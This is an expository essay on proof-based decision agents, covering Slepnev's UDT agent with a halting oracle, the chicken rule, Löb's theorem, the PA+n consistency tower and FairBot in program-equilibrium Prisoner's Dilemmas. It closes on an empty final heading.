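# Analysing an Agent's Behaviour in a Stronger Formal System than the Agent Uses

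## What are formal systems, and which two are involved here?

Decision theorists sometimes study idealised agents that choose by searching for proofs. Such an agent has a complete description of its situation, its own source code included, and a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms with rules for deducing theorems from them. It looks for theorems of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u" and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described one such agent. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of choice that members of the forum developed. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops. With its help the agent can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer could do.)

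Slepnev's agent also follows the chicken rule, which requires it to take any action that the system proves it will not take. If the system proves only truths, it cannot prove that the agent will not take an action a, because the agent would then take a and the theorem would be false. It also cannot prove that the agent will take some action b, because it could then prove that the agent will not take the others. The system therefore cannot prove which action the agent will take, yet Slepnev proves in two short lemmas exactly what the agent does.

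A proof is always a proof in some particular system, and two systems are involved here, so there is no contradiction. The agent searches its own system, S, and the theorems of S determine its action. An outside analyst uses the other system, T, to prove what the agent does. The agent's code doesn't refer to T, so the agent acts the same way whatever can be proved in T.

### Proofs as arithmetic

A proof in a formal system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A program can check such a list line by line if it can identify which sentences are axioms.

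Slepnev suggests Peano arithmetic (PA) for S. PA's axioms specify how zero, adding one, addition and multiplication work. They also include an induction axiom for each property that a formula in PA's language can express: if 0 has the property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

That language mentions only numbers, but sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and every such string can be coded as a number. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses this coding to express provability in arithmetic. A program can check whether the number n codes a proof in S of the sentence φ, so there is a formula of arithmetic for that relation. If n codes such a proof, PA proves that it does, and if not, PA proves that it does not. Putting "there is a number n such that" in front of the formula gives an arithmetical sentence meaning that φ has a proof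 in S, usually abbreviated □φ.

This asymmetry matters a great deal for agents that search for proofs. When φ has a proof, PA can prove □φ by exhibiting the number that codes the proof. When φ has no proof, PA can prove of each particular number that it does not code a proof of φ, but it may be unable to prove the general statement ¬□φ.

Three facts about the box do most of the work in this subject. Logicians call them the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. Writing S ⊢ φ for "S proves φ", they are:

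- if S ⊢ φ, then S ⊢ □φ;
- S ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ);
- S ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The second holds because one can join a proof of φ to a proof of φ→ψ and add ψ as a last line. The third is the first carried out inside S. *The Unprovability of Consistency* omits the full proof of the third for PA, which it says takes about a dozen pages.

### Truth, consistency and soundness

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. PA's axioms also hold in other structures, called non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than all of them. PA's theorems hold in all its models, so PA cannot prove a sentence that fails in some non-standard model, even if the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers.

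Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat agents as formulas of arithmetic and count an agent as cooperating when the corresponding sentence is true in the standard model. A proof is a way of finding out whether that sentence is true. An analyst who proves in T that the agent cooperates therefore learns something about the agent only if the theorem is true.

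A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. A sound system is consistent, since a contradiction can't be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Slepnev's post at first mixed up the two, claiming that S would be inconsistent if the chicken rule ever fired. A reader pointed out that this would show only that S had proved something false about the agent, which need not contradict anything else S proves, and Slepnev changed the word to "unsound".

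### What a system cannot prove about itself

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥, usually written Con(S), means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if S is consistent, includes PA and has axioms that a program can recognise, then S does not prove Con(S).

The proof uses a sentence G that S proves equivalent to its own unprovability, G ↔ ¬□G. Gödel showed how to construct such a sentence. Inside S, □G implies □□G by the third condition, and □¬□G by the equivalence and the second condition. Together these give □⊥. So S ⊢ Con(S) → ¬□G, and by the equivalence S ⊢ Con(S) → G. If S proved Con(S), it would therefore prove G. It would then prove □G by the first condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent.

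The theorem gives the standard example of a consistent but unsound system, PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent if PA is, because if it proved a contradiction, PA alone could refute the extra axiom and so prove Con(PA), which a consistent PA cannot do. But the extra axiom is false, because no proof of 0 = 1 in PA exists. For each n, the system proves that n does not code such a proof, yet it also proves that some number does. In its models, that "number" is a non-standard element and does not correspond to any finite list of sentences.

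An analyst who worked in PA+¬Con(PA) would never meet a contradiction but would reach badly wrong conclusions about agents. In that system, one can prove that a search for a PA-proof of any statement succeeds. If the agent used PA, the analyst would therefore "prove" that the chicken rule fires on the first action the agent checks, which never happens if PA is sound.

By Löb's theorem, if S ⊢ □φ→φ, then S ⊢ φ. This generalises Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and one can derive it from that theorem by considering S+¬φ, which is S with the negation of φ as a new axiom.

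1. Suppose S ⊢ □φ→φ. Then S+¬φ proves ¬□φ, that is, it proves that S does not prove φ.
2. S+¬φ is inconsistent exactly when S proves φ (this is just proof by contradiction), and S itself can prove this equivalence.
3. So S+¬φ proves that S+¬φ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S+¬φ is inconsistent.
5. By the equivalence in step 2, S proves φ.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* also shows the derivation in the reverse direction. When φ is ⊥, the sentence □φ→φ becomes □⊥→⊥, which is another way of writing Con(S), so a system that proves its own consistency proves ⊥.

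For a given sentence φ, the formula □φ→φ means that if S proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves this formula only if it already proves φ, so S cannot in general infer φ from the statement that S proves φ. An analyst who works outside S and believes it is sound can always make this inference, which accounts for most of the difference between what the analyst and the agent's system can establish.

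Löb's theorem sometimes lets the agent's own system prove what the agent will do. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, an agent that searches for proofs in PA and cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let C be the sentence that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. FairBot's definition gives PA ⊢ □C→C, so by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ C.

### The tower PA+n

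PA cannot prove its own consistency, and the simplest remedy is to add the consistency statement, Con(PA), as an axiom. The resulting system is PA+1. By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can add Con(PA+1) to get PA+2, and so on.

In box notation, where □φ means that PA proves φ, Con(PA) is ¬□⊥. PA+1 adds this axiom to PA, so it is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥. Con(PA+1) is therefore ¬□□⊥. In general, the axiom that takes PA+n to PA+(n+1) has n+1 boxes, which is how Barasz and colleagues define the tower. If PA is sound, so is every system in the tower. A sound system is consistent, so the axiom that states its consistency is true, and adding a true axiom keeps the system sound.

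Moving from PA to PA+1 makes a difference even for an agent as simple as DefectBot, which defects against everybody. PA proves from DefectBot's definition that it defects, but PA does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that no such proof exists would also prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves the result in one line. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction essential and rely on it when they build an agent that checks how its opponent treats DefectBot.

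### Three meanings of "stronger"

People often say that the analyst reasons in a stronger system than the agent. This can mean several things, and one can be true when another is false.

"Stronger" may mean that T extends S, so that T proves everything S proves and something more. Extending S doesn't by itself make T's predictions reliable, since PA+¬Con(PA) extends PA and gives the false predictions described above.

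"Stronger" may mean that T proves Con(S), as PA+1 does for PA. T can do this without extending S. For example, the basic axioms of arithmetic without induction, together with Con(PA), trivially prove Con(PA) but cannot prove some theorems of PA. Proving Con(S) also does not make T trustworthy. PA+1 with the further axiom ¬Con(PA+1) proves Con(PA) and is consistent if PA+1 is, but it is unsound.

Or it may mean that the analyst adds the premise that S is sound, so that whatever S proves is true. This is by far the strongest of the three, and no single sentence of arithmetic can express it, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences (Tarski's theorem). One substitute is to add □φ→φ to PA as a separate axiom for each sentence φ. Taking ⊥ for φ gives □⊥→⊥, which is Con(PA). Taking □⊥ for φ gives □□⊥→□⊥, which together with Con(PA) yields ¬□□⊥, which is Con(PA+1).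 Repeating this gives every axiom in the tower. The other option is to work in ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, where one can form the set of all natural numbers, define truth for arithmetic, and check that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. ZFC therefore proves that PA is sound, though this leaves open why anyone should believe it.

Slepnev's proof uses the soundness premise, which is stronger than necessary. Stiennon (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, rewrote the agent as a formula of PA and proved comparable results assuming that PA+1 is consistent. One can calculate how many consistency axioms a given agent requires.

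### Which system is PA?

In Slepnev's example, the agent uses PA. The analyst reasons outside PA and assumes that PA is sound. It is easy to lose track of this distinction, as one reader did in a long exchange in the comments under Slepnev's post.

The agent in the post has two actions, and Slepnev proves that it takes action 1. The reader asked which system the proof is carried out in, and argued that any system able to carry it out is unsound. In the reader's argument, the agent uses such a system as S. S then proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it does not take action 2. But the chicken rule makes the agent take action 2, so S has proved a falsehood.

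A reply pointed out that the system used to analyse the agent is different from the system the agent uses. If S is PA, the proof is "probably valid in something like ZFC". The objection's suggestion to "let the agent use it" fails because the ZFC theorem is about an agent that searches PA, and an agent that searches ZFC is a different agent. The argument for action 1 also works for the new agent, but, as the discussion notes, it then needs the soundness of ZFC as a premise. ZFC cannot prove its own soundness, and neither can PA.

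"Assume that PA is sound" is an assumption about PA, made outside it, though it can be misread as the first line of a proof in PA. An analyst working only in PA would need □φ→φ for sentences φ that PA does not prove, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ→φ only when it also proves φ.

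## How can an analyst prove what the agent will do?

Slepnev tested his agent on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the closed box alone or both. A predictor that knows the player very well has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

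Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it physically causes, recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in them. Players who follow this advice get $1,000, while players who take only the closed box get $1,000,000. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) count low scores on such problems against causal decision theory in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Updateless decision theory instead evaluates a choice by what follows if the agent's algorithm returns it wherever that algorithm runs, so the predictor's forecast changes with the choice.

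Slepnev writes the whole situation as a program U, which contains the agent as a subprogram A. The value of A() is 1 if the agent takes only the closed box and 2 if it takes both. Lightly rewritten, U looks like this:

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

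The predictor in this program is perfect because it runs the agent's code. Both calls to A return the same value, so U returns 1,000,000 if A()=1 and 1,000 if A()=2. The other two payoffs that the boxes seem to allow, 0 and 1,001,000, would require a wrong prediction.

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, another member of the forum, came up with the basic idea for the agent together. It works in three steps:

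1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, take a. (This is the chicken rule.)
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If there is no such number for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u found in step 2.

### Why the agent needs the chicken rule

In step 2, the agent uses the conditional "if A()=a, then U()=u" to stand for what would happen if it took action a. But in logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes both boxes, for example, then A()=1 → U()=u is true for every number u. A conditional is spurious if it holds only because the agent doesn't take the action, and it gives no useful information about what the action would lead to.

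*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes how true theorems could lead an agent without the chicken rule to choose badly. Suppose the first theorems the agent finds are A()=1 → U()=0 and A()=2 → U()=1000. It compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes. A()=1 is then false, which makes the first conditional true. S has proved nothing false, so its soundness does not prevent this mistake.

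*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to show how an agent can end up in this position. Its example is a choice between payoffs of 5 and 10, but the argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent has only steps 2 and 3 and tries possible payoffs in a fixed order, starting with 0 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2.

1. S proves A()=2 → U()=1000 from U's code, so the agent records 1,000 for action 2.
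2. Suppose S proves A()=2. Then S also proves A()≠1, and therefore A()=1 → U()=0, so the agent records 0 for action 1.
3. On that supposition, the agent takes action 2.
4. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so S proves □(A()=2) → A()=2.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves A()=2.

If S is sound, this agent really does take both boxes, and it gets 1,000.

Having the agent look for short proofs first doesn't reliably avoid the problem, even though the proofs that come straight from U's code are very short. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why. Replacing U with a program that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict makes the direct proofs long but hardly lengthens the spurious ones, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

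The chicken rule works differently. S already proves the correct payoff for each action from U's code, so if it also proved a different payoff for action a, it would prove A()≠a. The rule would then make the agent take a, so S would have proved something false. If S is sound, it therefore never proves a spurious payoff, and the agent never has to apply the rule.

Nesov compares this with the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In that proof, a program does the opposite of what the supposed decider predicts it will do. In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he recalls that he had formulated the rule by April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He later noticed that it gave a much neater result for agents with an oracle.

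Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But he proves that agents of this type need either the rule or something with the same effect. An agent with only steps 2 and 3 and a fixed search order is guaranteed the best payoff in every such problem only if, for each action, the first payoff it tries is at least as high as any possible payoff. If S proved A()≠a, this agent would record that top payoff for a, and would take an action that S had proved it would not take. This cannot happen if S is sound, just as with the chicken rule.

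Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches in this way, from the best outcome to the worst, but show that this protects only the agent doing the searching. Suppose a different program could return High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so PA also proves that returning Med would yield 3. If the same search evaluates this program's options and considers Med before High, it wrongly recommends Med. Nothing stops PA from proving that the program won't return Med, because its output doesn't depend on what PA proves about it.

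### The proof, line by line

Slepnev's two lemmas and conclusion take six lines. The first two lines are theorems of S, and the analyst proves the other four in T, using the premise that S is sound.

1. In S: A()=1 → U()=1000000. This follows from putting 1 in place of both calls to A in U's code.
2. In S: A()=2 → U()=1000. This follows in the same way from putting 2 in place of both calls.
3. In T: S proves neither A()≠1 nor A()≠2. If it proved either, the chicken rule would make the agent take an action that S had proved it would not take, so S would be unsound.
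4. In T: S proves no other payoff for either action. If S proved A()=1 → U()=42, for example, it could combine this with line 1. U() would then have to be both 42 and 1,000,000 if A()=1, so S would prove A()≠1, contradicting line 3. The same argument works for any other wrong payoff and for action 2.
5. In T: The agent passes step 1 without acting, and in step 2 it finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2.
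6. In T: A()=1 and U()=1000000.

The proofs of the first two lines in S don't depend on how A makes its choice, because the lines hold for any A that returns the same value each time. The reasoning in T uses the fact that S proves these lines, which the analyst can establish by writing out the two proofs and checking them.

Line 3 is different because it states that certain proofs do not exist. According to a reply to a reader of the post, S cannot prove the second lemma, which covers lines 3 and 4. If S could prove line 3, it could also prove Con(S), as with DefectBot. The analyst avoids this problem by assuming from the start that S is sound.

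Slepnev's agent adapts to the problem it faces. A program that always returns 1 would also win at Newcomb's problem without any proofs, as another reader pointed out, but it would do badly in a problem where action 2 is better. Lines 3 to 6 depend on Newcomb's problem only through the payoffs in lines 1 and 2. If S is sound and proves some payoff for each action, the same reasoning shows that the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, S can prove that both players cooperate if the agent cooperates and that both defect if it defects. Mutual cooperation has a higher payoff, so the agent cooperates.

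In other problems, S proves no payoff for some action, so the agent gives up at step 2. People in the discussion under the post acknowledged that such problems are easy to construct. The hope was that the agent would succeed roughly when a problem is "fair", meaning that the payoff depends only on the action and not on the algorithm that chose it. Nobody there claimed to have a strong argument that the problems the agent solves are the same as the fair ones.

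### Where the proof needs soundness

Line 3 uses the premise that S is sound. It would fail if the analyst assumed only that S is consistent, which is why Slepnev's correction to "unsound" mattered. An example is an agent that uses PA+¬Con(PA) as S and checks action 1 first when it applies the chicken rule.

S proves that PA is inconsistent, and S contains PA, so S proves that S is inconsistent too. S therefore proves that S proves every sentence, including A()≠1. S can then prove from the agent's code that the chicken rule makes the agent take action 1. So S proves A()=1, and therefore A()≠2.

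But S is consistent. Since it proves A()=1, it does not prove A()≠1, so the chicken rule does not make the agent take action 1. The agent then checks action 2, finds that S proves A()≠2, and takes both boxes. It gets 1,000, although S proves that it takes only the closed box. S can prove this falsehood and still be consistent because it cannot prove that the agent takes action 2.

A comment under Slepnev's post derives the general form of this result for an agent with two actions. If S is consistent but S + Con(S) is inconsistent, the agent takes whichever action it checks second. To prove line 3, an analyst must therefore rule out such systems, and can do so by assuming that S is sound.

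### The oracle and the analyst's premise

Soares and Fallenstein excuse the agent's need for an oracle, because they want to define what it means to choose the best action rather than provide a practical algorithm.

A reader of Slepnev's post suspected that the oracle was circular, because the agent calls the oracle with questions about the agent itself. A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, and one cannot simply define it to answer questions about programs that call the oracle itself.

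The reply was that it never does so directly. The agent asks whether a program that lists all of S's proofs will ever reach a proof of some sentence, such as A()≠1. That program doesn't call the oracle. The sentence is about A, which does call it, but the program only compares strings of symbols. S also needs few assumptions about the oracle. According to the same discussion, it seems to be enough to assume in S that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, which guarantees that both calls to A in U return the same value.

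The soundness of PA applies to A()≠1, even though A calls a halting oracle and no computer could run it, because A()≠1 can be written as a sentence about the natural numbers. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on translating such agents into logical formulas, explains how. A formula of arithmetic can express that the program with a given code number halts and returns a given value, even if the program calls a halting oracle. PA can also prove, from the source code, how the program's output depends on what is provable. So if PA is sound, it proves A()≠1 only if A()≠1 is true.

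When S is PA and T is ZFC, T proves the premise that lines 3 to 6 require, so ZFC proves A()=1 without any extra assumption about PA.

### Why the analyst's theorem doesn't trigger the chicken rule

The chicken rule responds only to theorems of S, so T can prove A()=1 without being unsound. A reader who had objected that any system able to prove A()=1 must be unsound was told this, and asked why T could not serve as S. The post requires S only to be sound and to prove the payoff of each action, and T seems to meet both conditions. But replacing S with T changes the agent. Let A_S be the agent that searches for proofs in S, and let A_T be the same agent searching in T instead. The analyst has shown that T proves A_S()=1, and therefore A_S()≠2. For the chicken rule to make A_T take action 2, T would have to prove A_T()≠2, which is a sentence about a different program.

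If S and T are both sound, A_S and A_T both take only the closed box. But T cannot prove that they make the same choice. If it could, then together with A_S()=1 it would prove A_T()=1 and therefore A_T()≠2, so A_T would take both boxes. The objection depends on the two agents being interchangeable within T, which a sound T cannot prove.

The reader also considered a weaker T that could prove A()=1 but not infer A()≠2. Another commenter replied that the analyst doesn't have to give up any standard rule of reasoning, because the value of A() depends on what S proves. T can prove both A()=1 and A()≠2, and both are true.

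## Why can the agent's own system not prove it?

T proves that Slepnev's agent takes only the closed box, but S does not, for two separate reasons. One is the chicken rule, which Slepnev and Nesov deliberately put into the agent. The other is a limit on what a formal system can prove about searches that fail, and it applies even to agents without a chicken rule.

The chicken rule is the simpler of the two obstacles. If S proved A()=1, the agent would take action 2 instead. This comes entirely from the agent's code, and changing the code can remove it. In Benson-Tilsen's example of an agent without the rule, S proves which action the agent takes.

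### Successful and failed searches

When an agent's search for a proof of φ succeeds, PA can prove □φ by checking the proof. When the search fails, PA would have to prove ¬□φ, which it cannot do for any φ if it is consistent.

The argument is the same as for the sentence that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove φ, so PA ⊢ ¬□φ → Con(PA). If PA proved ¬□φ, it would therefore prove its own consistency. Slepnev made the same point about S in the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The argument applies however hopeless the search is, so PA cannot prove even that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 fails.

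An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a sharper version, PA ⊢ □¬□φ → □φ. In words, if PA proves that φ has no proof, then PA proves φ. One can derive it in three steps:

1. Since PA ⊢ ¬□φ → Con(PA), a proof of ¬□φ would yield a proof of Con(PA).
2. By Gödel's theorem, which PA can also prove, a proof of Con(PA) would yield a proof of ⊥.
3. A proof of ⊥ would yield a proof of φ.

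So PA can prove that a search fails only if the search in fact succeeds.

Another exercise in the same chapter is about what would follow if failed searches were as easy to verify as successful ones. The third Hilbert–Bernays–Löb condition, □φ → □□φ, covers successful searches. Its counterpart for failed searches would be ¬□φ → □¬□φ. When φ is ⊥, this means that if PA is consistent, PA proves that it is consistent. But if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. The counterpart therefore implies □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent.

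### The Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code

Simple programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma show the effect of failed searches without the chicken rule. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Nisan Stiennon's payoffs, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

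In the version that Barasz and colleagues study, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. DefectBot always defects and CooperateBot always cooperates, regardless of the other's code. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two such programs defect against each other if their code differs even slightly.

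A program could instead run its opponent and copy what the opponent does. But if two programs of this kind meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a version that avoids the regress by cooperating outright with some probability ε and running the opponent only the rest of the time. FairBot avoids it in a different way, by searching for a proof about the opponent. Writing FB for FairBot and X for its opponent, its definition is

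[FB(X)=C] ↔ □[X(FB)=C].

### FairBot against DefectBot

PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot's search therefore fails, so PA+1 also proves that FairBot defects.

PA can carry out most of the argument. Since PA refutes the sentence "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", it proves that this sentence is equivalent to ⊥. A proof of one would then yield a proof of the other, so PA also proves that □[DB(FB)=C] is equivalent to □⊥. Together with FairBot's definition, this gives

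PA ⊢ [FB(DB)=C] ↔ □⊥.

By this theorem, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent. A proof in PA that FairBot defects would therefore give a proof of Con(PA), which PA does not have if it is consistent. If PA is sound, it does not prove that FairBot cooperates either, because □⊥ is false.

FairBot's code does not respond to theorems about FairBot's own choice, so the problem comes only from the "else" branch, which FairBot reaches when its search fails. Slepnev's agent has this problem in addition to the one caused by the chicken rule, because it gets past step 1 only if its searches for proofs of A()≠1 and A()≠2 both fail.

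A program's failed search can also change the outcome of a game when another program has to prove something about it. In an example from *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post about programs of this kind, an opponent called Explobot would cooperate if it took a certain "else" branch. FairBot cannot prove that Explobot takes this branch, so it defects, and Explobot then defects too.

A comment under that post discusses EsotericBot, which cooperates only if its opponent cooperates and some system W does not prove that the opponent will. To cooperate with EsotericBot, FairBot must prove in its own system that W does not prove FairBot will cooperate, and therefore that W is consistent. If both programs use PA and PA is consistent, they can't cooperate with each other.

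### FairBot against itself

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This can be proved in PA by applying Löb's theorem to the single sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Without that proof, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible, because the copies might both find proofs that the other cooperates or both fail to. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that treats the players as two separate programs, FB₁ and FB₂, and does not use the fact that their choices are identical. Let A be the sentence that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and B the sentence that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁.

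1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B, from the two programs' definitions.
2. PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → (A∧B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A∧B, by Löb's theorem.

A direct argument can replace line 4 and show the kind of reasoning used in PA. The method that produces Gödel's sentence G also produces a sentence L for which PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), where φ is A∧B.

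1. Suppose □L. Then PA proves L, and therefore proves □L → φ. PA also proves □L, by the third Hilbert–Bernays–Löb condition. So PA proves φ. This reasoning is available inside PA, so PA ⊢ □L → □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □φ → φ, from the FairBots' definitions. So PA ⊢ □L → φ.
3. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L, so PA ⊢ L.
4. PA has now proved L, so PA ⊢ □L.
5. PA ⊢ φ, from steps 2 and 4.

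FairBot cooperates when its search succeeds, so PA can prove that it cooperates by proving that a proof exists, and never has to prove that some sentence lacks one. Barasz and colleagues attribute the result to this feature of the program. By the same argument, two copies of a program that defects when PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, would both defect.

The proof also works for FairBots that use different systems, even systems that contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+¬Con(PA) cooperates with one that searches in PA+1. Both systems contain all of PA's theorems, so a proof in PA is enough to make either program cooperate, and the argument above can be formalized in PA.

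PA+¬Con(PA) proves a false statement about how FairBot plays against DefectBot. A FairBot that searches for proofs in this system defects, but the system proves its own inconsistency and therefore proves that this FairBot cooperates.

### What the agent's system does prove

PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it does prove Con(PA) → [FB(DB)=D]. PA+1 adds only the axiom Con(PA) and keeps PA's rules of inference, so it proves that FairBot defects. In general, PA+1 proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → ψ.

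S proves a similar conditional about Slepnev's agent. The argument below draws on a lemma that Slepnev posted under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and a commenter's extension of it. Here □ means provability in S, and the agent checks action 1 first when it applies the chicken rule.

1. S ⊢ □(A()≠1) → A()=1. This is the chicken rule for action 1.
2. S ⊢ □(A()≠1) → □⊥. If S proves A()≠1, it also proves that it has done so. By line 1, it then proves A()=1, which contradicts A()≠1.
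3. S ⊢ (Con(S) ∧ □(A()≠2)) → A()=2. By line 2, if S is consistent, the rule doesn't apply to action 1, so the agent goes on to check action 2.
4. S ⊢ □(A()≠2) → □□⊥. If S proves A()≠2, it also proves that it has done so. By line 3, it then proves Con(S) → A()=2, and therefore ¬Con(S), which is □⊥.
5. S ⊢ ¬□□⊥ → A()=1. If ¬□□⊥ holds, then S proves neither A()≠1 nor A()≠2, by lines 2 and 4. It therefore proves no wrong payoff for either action, so the agent finds the correct payoffs and takes action 1.

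The premise ¬□□⊥ means that S+Con(S) is consistent. For an agent that uses PA, line 5 is PA ⊢ Con(PA+1) → A()=1.

Lines 1 to 4 replace the analyst's assumption that S is sound, and line 5 repeats the rest of the analyst's proof inside S. Making this fully formal takes some work, because S has to rule out every wrong payoff at once instead of one at a time. Stiennon wrote out proofs of this kind for a similar agent and had to show, for example, that whenever one number is greater than another, PA proves that it is. The only thing S cannot supply is the premise that S+Con(S) is consistent. That premise implies that S is consistent, so if S proved it, S would also prove its own consistency.

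S can still prove some definite statements about such agents. A commenter under Slepnev's post proposed a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent and an opponent B that cooperates if and only if both make the same move. Slepnev argued that S cannot prove that the agent's chicken rule won't apply, and therefore cannot prove A()=B(). The commenter replied that this inference was far too general, since S can prove A()=A(), and Slepnev accepted that the argument was wrong.

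Stiennon's analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a less trivial example. Both players use the same formula, but each has a different label as input, so it isn't obvious that they act alike. Each has a chicken rule. If that rule doesn't apply, the player cooperates if PA proves that cooperating gives it a higher payoff than defecting, and defects otherwise. PA can prove that the two make the same choice by considering three cases:

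- If PA is inconsistent, the chicken rule makes both defect.
- If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, the rule makes both cooperate.
- If PA+1 is consistent, the rule doesn't apply. If one player cooperates, PA has proved that cooperating gives it a higher payoff, which is possible only if cooperating pays 1 and defecting pays 0. PA has then also proved that the players act alike, so it proves that the other player gains by cooperating too, and the other cooperates.

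PA therefore proves without any premise that the players act alike. From this it proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, and the players act on that theorem and cooperate. PA still cannot prove that they cooperate, because it cannot rule out the first case.

### Why S cannot supply the missing premise

S cannot safely get the premise by accepting that whatever it proves is true, as FairBot illustrates. FairBot is attractive partly because, if PA is sound, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

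For a given opponent X, let φ be the sentence that X cooperates with FairBot. The guarantee that X won't exploit FairBot is then [FB(X)=C] → φ, which by FairBot's definition is equivalent to □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it can prove φ. The guarantee matters most against DefectBot, but DefectBot always defects, so a consistent PA cannot prove the guarantee in that case.

One could add □φ → φ to PA as an axiom for every sentence φ, where □ still means provability in PA. The new system proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot and that Slepnev's agent, which uses PA, takes only the closed box. But the added axioms cover only the truth of PA's theorems, not the truth of the new system's theorems, so an agent that searched for proofs in the new system would face the same problem again.

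One might try to avoid this with a system S* whose axioms state that everything S* itself proves is true, but S* is inconsistent. Such a system exists, because axioms can refer to the system that contains them, just as a program can refer to its own source code. But S* then proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ now means provability in S*, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ. If Slepnev's agent used S*, the chicken rule would make it take whichever action it checked first. A FairBot that used S* would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and would cooperate with it.

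## How much stronger must the analyst's system be?

Slepnev's proof assumes that S is sound, but the derivation inside S needs only the premise ¬□□⊥. For an agent that uses PA, this premise is Con(PA+1), a single sentence of arithmetic. PA+2 has it as an axiom, so an analyst can prove in PA+2 that the agent takes only the closed box, without using set theory or a definition of truth.

The weaker premise also covers some agents whose system is unsound. Suppose the agent's S is PA+¬Con(PA+1), which is PA with the false axiom that PA+1 is inconsistent. If S were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA+1), and therefore Con(PA), so PA would be inconsistent too. PA can prove this implication, so adding Con(S) to S has the same effect as adding Con(PA). The result is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is inconsistent, which by Gödel's theorem is consistent if PA+1 is. The premise therefore holds. PA also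 proves, without the false axiom, that the premise leads this agent to take only the closed box, so the agent takes only that box. The agent that used PA+¬Con(PA) took both boxes because S+Con(S) is inconsistent in its case.

### Stiennon's agent

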